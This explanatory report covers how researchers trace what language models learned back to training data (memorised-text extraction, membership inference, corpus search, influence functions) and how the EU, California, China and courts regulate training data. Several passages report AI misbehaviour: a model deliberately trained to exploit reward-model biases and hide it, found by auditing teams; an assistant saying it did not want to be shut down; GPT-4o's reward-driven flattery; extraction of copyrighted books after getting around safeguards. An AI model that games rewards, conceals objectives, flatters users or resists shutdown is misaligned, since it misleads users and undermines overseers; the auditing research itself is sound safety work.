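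If the trained models solved most of the problems that the base model, even with worked examples, solved less than once in 10,000 attempts, it would be reasonable to say that feedback had taught them new abilities. If worked examples alone closed most of the gap between the base model and the trained models, feedback had mainly brought out abilities the base model already had. To find out how much prior exposure a skill needs, researchers would have to repeat the controlled study with larger models and vary the number of examples of the skill separately from their share of the training text.

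## Tracing what a model knows back to its data

Researchers can't easily tell whether feedback taught a model something new unless they know what its earlier training text contained. An author who suspects a company trained on her book has a similar problem, as does an engineer trying to learn why a model keeps giving a wrong date. How much they can find out depends mostly on what the developer lets them examine.

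| What the auditor has | Method | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Extraction | The model has memorised a text |
| The probabilities it gives to tokens | Membership inference | A text was probably in the training data |
| The training text | Text search | The same words occur in the training data |
| The training text and the parameters | Influence functions | A document probably affected an answer |

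### Recovering memorised text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs they suspected were memorised and confirmed that 604 were, including some with people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT for about $200.

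A long exact copy is strong evidence of memorisation because it is unlikely to arise by chance. Even if a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this to measure how much text 14 open-weight models had memorised from 200 books. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token, and ordinary prose is seldom that predictable.

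Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. An average over many books would have hidden these exceptions.

Companies train their commercial models to avoid reciting copyrighted text, and often filter the output as well. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of a Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the team used different settings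 for each. Most tests on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised.

Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model didn't memorise it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show whether it had memorised the rest. A successful extraction also leaves some doubt about the source, since the model may have learned passages of a famous book from the many web pages that quote them, as well as from a copy of the book.

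### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference relies on weaker traces. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that a document was in the training data. But boilerplate has a low loss even if the model hasn't trained on it, so most tests are designed to correct for how predictable the text is. One test subtracts a second model's loss on the same document, and another divides the loss by the document's compressed size.

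Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models had trained on the Pile, a public collection with a separate test set, so the team knew which documents were in the training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random document from the training data higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. No test exceeded 0.6 on any source except computer code, where the best reached about 0.72.

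The team found two main reasons for this. Each document is a tiny part of a huge training set, and the model usually trains on it only about once, so it leaves little trace. Unseen documents also share a lot of wording with the training data. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. The tests did better on documents with less overlap, but overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the tests worked best on code, where the figure was 76.9 per cent.

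Earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many used unseen documents written after the model's training data ended, so a test could succeed by detecting newer subjects and phrases. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few words in a training document could make the tests confidently classify it as unseen. This is a serious weakness in a privacy audit, because a slightly altered medical record may still reveal the patient's details.

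A better test compares the model's loss on a document with the losses of many other models, some trained on that document and some not, to see which group it resembles more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for this purpose, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

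This was clearly better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size. Repetition made detection easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the text instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. So developers who repeat their best pages also make their use of those pages easier to detect.

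Even the better test is unreliable for a single document. For many documents, it had close to a 50% chance of correctly detecting that the model had trained on them, so the verdict could change with the random order of the training data. The test is also far too expensive for a large model. Hayes and colleagues used 128 comparison models per test, and based on the Olmo team's estimate, 128 models like the larger Olmo 3 would cost about $350 million. An auditor with thousands of documents from one publisher could combine many weak results, but would need similar documents that the model certainly hadn't trained on.

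A model can show signs of having trained on a document and still be very unlikely to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 documents that the membership test rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Yet even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Searching the training text

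An auditor who has the training text can check directly whether it contains a document, rather than having to infer it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the Allen Institute for AI's public training data for the wording of a model's answers. For the largest OLMo-2 model, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. It takes about four and a half seconds to process an answer of ordinary length.

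The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program goes to where the phrase would be in the sorted list and compares it with the entries on either side. For each position in the model's answer, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are, and shows up to ten documents for each.

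When an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the model's training data, and a user could open the pages and judge whether they were trustworthy. In another case, a calculation in the model's answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in its post-training data, so a correct step may not be original reasoning.

Liu and colleagues caution that these matches are not evidence of what caused the answer. The model might have learned the fact from other pages and, because the phrasing is common, produced the same sentence without the matching document. Later training may also have overwritten the effect of a document seen early on.

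A search for exact words can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, leaving short fragments that many files shared. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Paraphrased prose would cause the same problem, as would output that combines facts from several documents.

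### Estimating what each document did

Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating, without retraining the model, how an answer would change if a document were added to or removed from the training data. The calculation starts from the gradient, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust the parameters. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document makes the answer more probable.

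The effect also depends on the rest of the training data, which may strongly resist a change to one parameter and hardly affect another. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a formula that takes this into account. For one extra copy of a document in a training set of N documents, it amounts to

change in the answer's loss ≈ −(1/N) × g_answer · (H⁻¹ g_document)

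Here g_answer and g_document are the two gradients. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the effect on parameters that can't change much without worsening the model's predictions on the other documents.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (2, −1) for the answer and (3, 1) for the document. Without H, the product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so adding the document seems to lower the answer's loss. Now suppose that changing the first parameter raises the loss on the rest of the data ten times as much as an equal change to the second. Accounting for this with H changes the document's gradient to (0.3, 1) and the product to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so adding the document would make the answer slightly less probable.

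The full Hessian is far too big to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they left out the attention layers.

They found that larger models drew on more abstract similarities. One of the answers they traced was an AI assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a search for matching words would have missed two of the most influential texts. The top one was a scene from a novel in which scientists prepare to leave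 the computer Hal behind, and another was about a man close to death in a desert.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to a complete pretraining set of 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers and stores it for later queries. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. If storage grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the same kind of index for the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining text would need about 3,200 terabytes.

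BM25 is an ordinary search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer. Its top ten results included a passage that stated the fact for 84.5 per cent of facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But training the finished model for one more step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage retrieved by BM25.

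The team concludes that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. This is plausible, but the test favours TrackStar. TrackStar picks passages whose gradients resemble the answer's, and a training step follows the gradient, so training on those passages tends to make the answer more likely. The test also measures a passage's effect if it were added at the end of training, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it.

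### Comparing the estimates with real retraining

Researchers can check an influence estimate by removing the documents whose influence was estimated and retraining the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common form of this check, in which researchers train 100 models, each on a different half of the data. They use the influence scores to rank the models by predicted loss on a given text, then compare that ranking with the actual one.

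Influence estimates for language models have often been disappointing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing data or changing its weight. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of parameters achieves it, but neither is true of a large model. They say their estimates describe a small adjustment to the finished model, so the estimates could miss any larger reorganisation that a document caused during training.

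In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the right kind of text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a particular point of grammar or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They looked only at cases that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently mattered there, and checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences among the ten most influential.

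For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten were of the right kind. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", only 30 per cent were, although BM25 scored 100 per cent just by matching words. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent, but many of the other sentences were still relevant. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten for a fact mentioned only one half of it. A sentence about Warsaw that doesn't mention Poland could still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer.

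Removing the sentences had surprisingly little effect on factual accuracy, which fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on facts that Wikipedia mentioned at least ten times. The model trained without the sentences lost 261 facts but must have gained about 160 others, since the net loss was only about 100. The team thinks that deleting so many names also removed some wrong answers the model might otherwise have given. The models were small, with one training run per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the results show that even retraining doesn't always make it clear where a fact came from.

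Much better estimates are possible, but they take more computation. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate how an answer depends on each training document by following the gradient back through the whole training run. Their method predicts almost perfectly how a particular model would have changed if some of its data had been left out. Earlier methods estimated the average effect over many possible training runs, which can differ from the effect in the run that produced the model.

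According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing such a gradient costs about as much as training the model. Each calculation covers every possible removal, but for only one answer. Tracing a single answer from the larger Olmo 3 model would therefore cost on the order of $2.75 million. It would also require the data, the code and the exact order of training.

### Why most knowledge has no single source

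Extraction works best on text that a model has stored almost word for word, but most of what a model learns isn't stored that way. Suppose a thousand pages give a ferry's departure time as noon. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each page has almost no influence, even though together they are the reason for the answer. An auditor looking for the most influential page may find one that matters slightly more for an incidental reason, such as its phrasing.

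Experiments support this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied one property of a training set at a time and found that redundant and distracting documents both made attribution less accurate. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts. Chang and colleagues add that a model may learn very common facts early in training. By the end, it predicts them so well that their gradients are small, and the pages it learned them from no longer stand out.

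Skills are spread even more widely across the training data, since documents that show a method can affect how a model handles many problems without containing any of the answers. To trace a skill, an auditor would need some idea of which documents contribute to it, and would then have to estimate the effect of removing them as a group.

Feedback makes tracing even harder. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has written, so there may be no outside document to find. Even if the developer saved those answers, their text wouldn't show whether training had made them more or less probable. If a reward model scored the answers, the scores depend on thousands of comparisons by different people, each of which had a slight effect. OpenAI could link GPT-4o's flattery to a new reward based on users' ratings, but no single rating caused it.

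Influence methods have barely begun to deal with this. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for pretrained models, even when studying the assistant that objected to being shut down. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models trained in several stages, but one of its main accuracy checks used a model with only about 1.6 million parameters.

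### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether training has given a model an unintended objective, but has no particular answer to trace. Researchers can practise this by training a model with a secret objective and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set four teams this task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

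Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and hide this. The model also exploited other biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

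Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, held conversations designed to draw out the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck may also have played a part. The three successful teams had access to both the training data and the parameters, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the biases. An objective that emerged from many small rewards might not leave evidence that is so easy to search for.

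Anthropic later tried to automate the work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. In the game, the researchers could mark each attempt because they knew the right answer, but a real auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search missed it.

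## What regulators ask about training data, and whether it helps

Few outsiders get the training text or the parameters that the best audits require, so most depend on what developers publish. The European Union, California and China now regulate training data directly. The EU also requires tests of the most powerful models, which reflects a second view, that regulators should examine the models themselves.

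### Regulate the data or test the model

The best argument for regulating the data is that some problems are easier to find there than in the finished model. Tests can easily miss a backdoor, but someone who can search the training text has a chance of finding the planted documents. An honest list of sources would also show whether a developer used a particular book, while failing to extract the book from the model doesn't show that it was left out. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) add in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that without such information, copyright holders can't tell whether companies respect their wishes, and privacy regulators can't tell whether a model was trained on sensitive data.

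The argument for testing the model is that nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from its training text. Training on lists of numbers and on examples of insecure code has changed models in ways that the contents didn't suggest, and reinforcement learning may involve no outside document to disclose. Even after reading the whole corpus, a regulator would still have to run the model to find out whether it flatters users.

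These arguments are about different faults, so they support doing both. Testers can use records of the data to decide what to look for. For example, if a developer has started rewarding answers that users rate highly, testers should check for sycophancy. Access to the data and the parameters also seemed to help the teams in Anthropic's auditing game.

Regulators also need access to a model to test it. By May 2026, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without securing access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers and, if those are insufficient, to evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory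 Powers*.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

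| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media |
| Pages it crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
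| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
| Human feedback and other sources | A description in words |
| Total text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Exact mix of sources | Nothing |
| Selection to improve ability | Nothing |

The Commission says it left out the exact mix of data and the details of curation to protect trade secrets. Without this information, it is hard to work out what a model learned. The Olmo team kept less than 4 per cent of the Common Crawl documents it started with, so knowing that a developer used Common Crawl is little help in working out whether it used a particular page. The proportions matter too, because a model can learn almost nothing from a small source until that source's share of the data passes a threshold.

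The ranges are also very wide. The middle one spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard, who compares the published summaries, found Grok 4.5 in the same range as an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting ranges when the group had proposed exact figures for size and composition.

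Some of the remaining requirements are unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that the top 10 per cent of domains could mean 10 per cent for each type of content or 10 per cent overall. The section on synthetic data excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich data". A developer might argue that this exclusion covers models such as ReScraper, which both clean and rewrite web pages.

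### What developers have filed

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five public summaries of training content, none from a leading developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Many more appeared around the start of enforcement in August. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list that uses the same grading method, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes should have one but don't.

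The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both. Small developers and public projects took nearly all the top grades, so writing a good summary is evidently manageable. However, the grades don't measure whether a summary is accurate, and outsiders seldom have the data needed to check.

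OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the version. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" where the template calls for domain names. It describes the private data it obtained from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", in a sentence it also used for GPT-5.5 with only the model's name changed.

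OpenAI also answers "no" when asked whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but then says it may have used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers could be true if "the AI model" means Astra, which wasn't yet on the market. A hurried reader might still conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on its users' chats.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only domain endings such as .com and .org, not website names. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled, although the template for these summaries explicitly requires this.

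The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August. Mondaq reports that the requests about copyright and training data went to companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Companies that published vague summaries would therefore not have received those requests. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies, and notes that a request doesn't imply a breach.

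Voluntary disclosure is also limited. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers had also made the criteria stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic credit for disclosing its crawler and how website owners can opt out, which is information those owners can use.

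### California, China and South Korea

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. Unlike the EU's template, the law also requires them to describe how and why they cleaned or otherwise modified the data. But it has no penalties of its own and lets developers give dataset sizes in general ranges.

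OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short, general statements. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

China goes further by regulating the content of the data. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require lawful sources, consent or another legal basis for personal information, and steps to make training data more accurate and diverse. They also require clear instructions and training for the people who label data, which presumably covers those who compare answers. A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, tells developers to reject a source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. It also tells them to manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, 98 per cent of which must pass,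 and to test the model's answers.

A sample of 4,000 is enough to estimate how common a problem is, but it is almost useless for finding planted text. If an attacker had put 250 documents among the 9.7 billion the Olmo team kept, the chance of the sample including any of them would be about 1 in 10,000. The Chinese rules also define harm partly by political criteria, so a developer that follows them may remove accurate text about politics.

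South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, to be able to give an overview of their training data.

### Opting out

EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. Rightsholders usually opt out through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to obey these files.

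The main weakness is that robots.txt applies only to the website that publishes it, while copies of a work may be on many others. The European Commission is finishing a study of a central register that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works wherever they appear, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Such a register could help with exact copies but would have trouble with paraphrases.

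Opting out also seldom keeps a model from learning a fact that many other pages repeat. It is more useful for protecting the author's wording. The author must opt out before training, though, because removing a page from a dataset doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already learned from it.

Some people have little real choice over whether companies use their data for AI. The European Commission says that creators can't upload videos to YouTube without letting Google use the data, according to TRT World's *EU launches an antitrust probe into Google's data use for AI*. Anthropic used to train on Claude users' chats only if they agreed, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that since September 2025 the company may do so unless they opt out.

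Widespread refusals would change what models learn. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the text in C4, and that 5 per cent was fully off limits. Better-maintained sources were especially likely to restrict crawling. As an alternative, the team assembled about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text. Two small models trained on this corpus did about as well as others of their size. The Chinchilla rule suggests 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, which would require about ten passes over the corpus. Repeating the text that often would lose much of the benefit of the additional tokens.

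### Whether a model contains a copy

Courts have had to decide whether training a model on a work is more like reading it or copying it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued in California over the training of Claude on their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, and compared it to a person learning to write by reading. He assumed for the sake of argument that the model had memorised the books, but the authors had not claimed that it gave users infringing copies.

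He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. He rejected the comparison with teaching people to write, because one model can produce countless works that compete with the originals. Meta still won, because the writers who sued had presented no good evidence that such competition hurt their sales. Experts could not make Llama reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the writers' books.

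European courts have dealt more directly with what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the models' parameters contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored only as numbers that determine probabilities. It ruled that the data-mining exception covers copying text to analyse it but not storing the work in the model. The decision was open to appeal.

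A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its parameters didn't store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside Britain, and didn't argue that the model contained its pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

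The two European rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that a model could output whole lyrics, while the London court had no such evidence for the photographs. A single model can reproduce some works and not others, because memorisation varies so much between works. Asking whether a model contains a particular work therefore makes more sense than asking whether models contain copies in general. Courts would still have to decide how likely an exact reproduction must be before the model counts as containing the work, since a model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text.

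The Court of Justice of the EU may clarify whether training a chatbot involves reproducing the works it learns from. This is one of the questions in case C-250/25, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google. In July 2026, the Commission said the case was still pending.

### Feedback and rewards

Regulators ask much more about web pages than about post-training, although a relatively small amount of feedback can change how a model treats its users. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as one of several types of text. OpenAI says it worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work for Astra. Neither company says how many comparisons it collected, who made them or what instructions they had. They also don't describe their reward models or how they balanced safety against users' approval.

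GPT-4o's flattery shows what such a form can miss. Under the template, OpenAI would have reported that it trained on users' data, but not that it had turned their ratings into a reward. Reward design isn't data, so a law about training content doesn't cover it. It could still be in the documents that regulators examine in confidence when they evaluate a model.

Developers may not know all the details of their own training data. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list from Surge AI, a contractor that supplied training data for Claude. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge AI had reportedly drawn up on its own. A duty to disclose post-training data would therefore have to cover contractors' instructions too.

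The template is also weak on synthetic text. OpenAI names three of its own models as generators for Astra, but says it also used specialised models that it doesn't name. Anthropic lists only the types of model it used. Naming the generator matters because a model can pass on hidden traits to another built from the same base model. A fuller disclosure would include the prompts, the share of synthetic text at each training stage, and whether the generator and the new model share a base.

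### What an outsider could verify

A disclosure is more useful if someone other than the developer can check it.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary | Whether it exists and has specific answers | Whether the answers are true |
| Obey robots.txt | Visits by the named crawler, in a website's own logs | Unnamed crawlers and copies from other sites |
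| Name public datasets | The contents, if the version is known | Which pages passed the filters |
| Leave out a particular work | Use of the work, if the model can reproduce it | Use that leaves no clear trace |
| Remove illegal content | Very little | Most of the training text |
| Describe synthetic text and feedback | Very little | Prompts, raters, rewards and proportions |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The results, with access to the model | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

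The list of crawled domains is probably the most useful part of the EU's template, because website owners could compare it with their own records. The Commission could enforce this requirement without seeing any training text, by rejecting summaries that give categories instead of domain names. It could also require developers to state which versions of Common Crawl and other public datasets they used.

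For most of the other duties, someone independent would have to examine the data. With a search tool like OLMoTrace, a developer could let an approved auditor run searches without publishing the text. The auditor could look for a given book, a leaked medical record or a suspicious phrase. The auditor would also need evidence, such as training logs and saved copies of the model, that the developer had trained the model on the same text.
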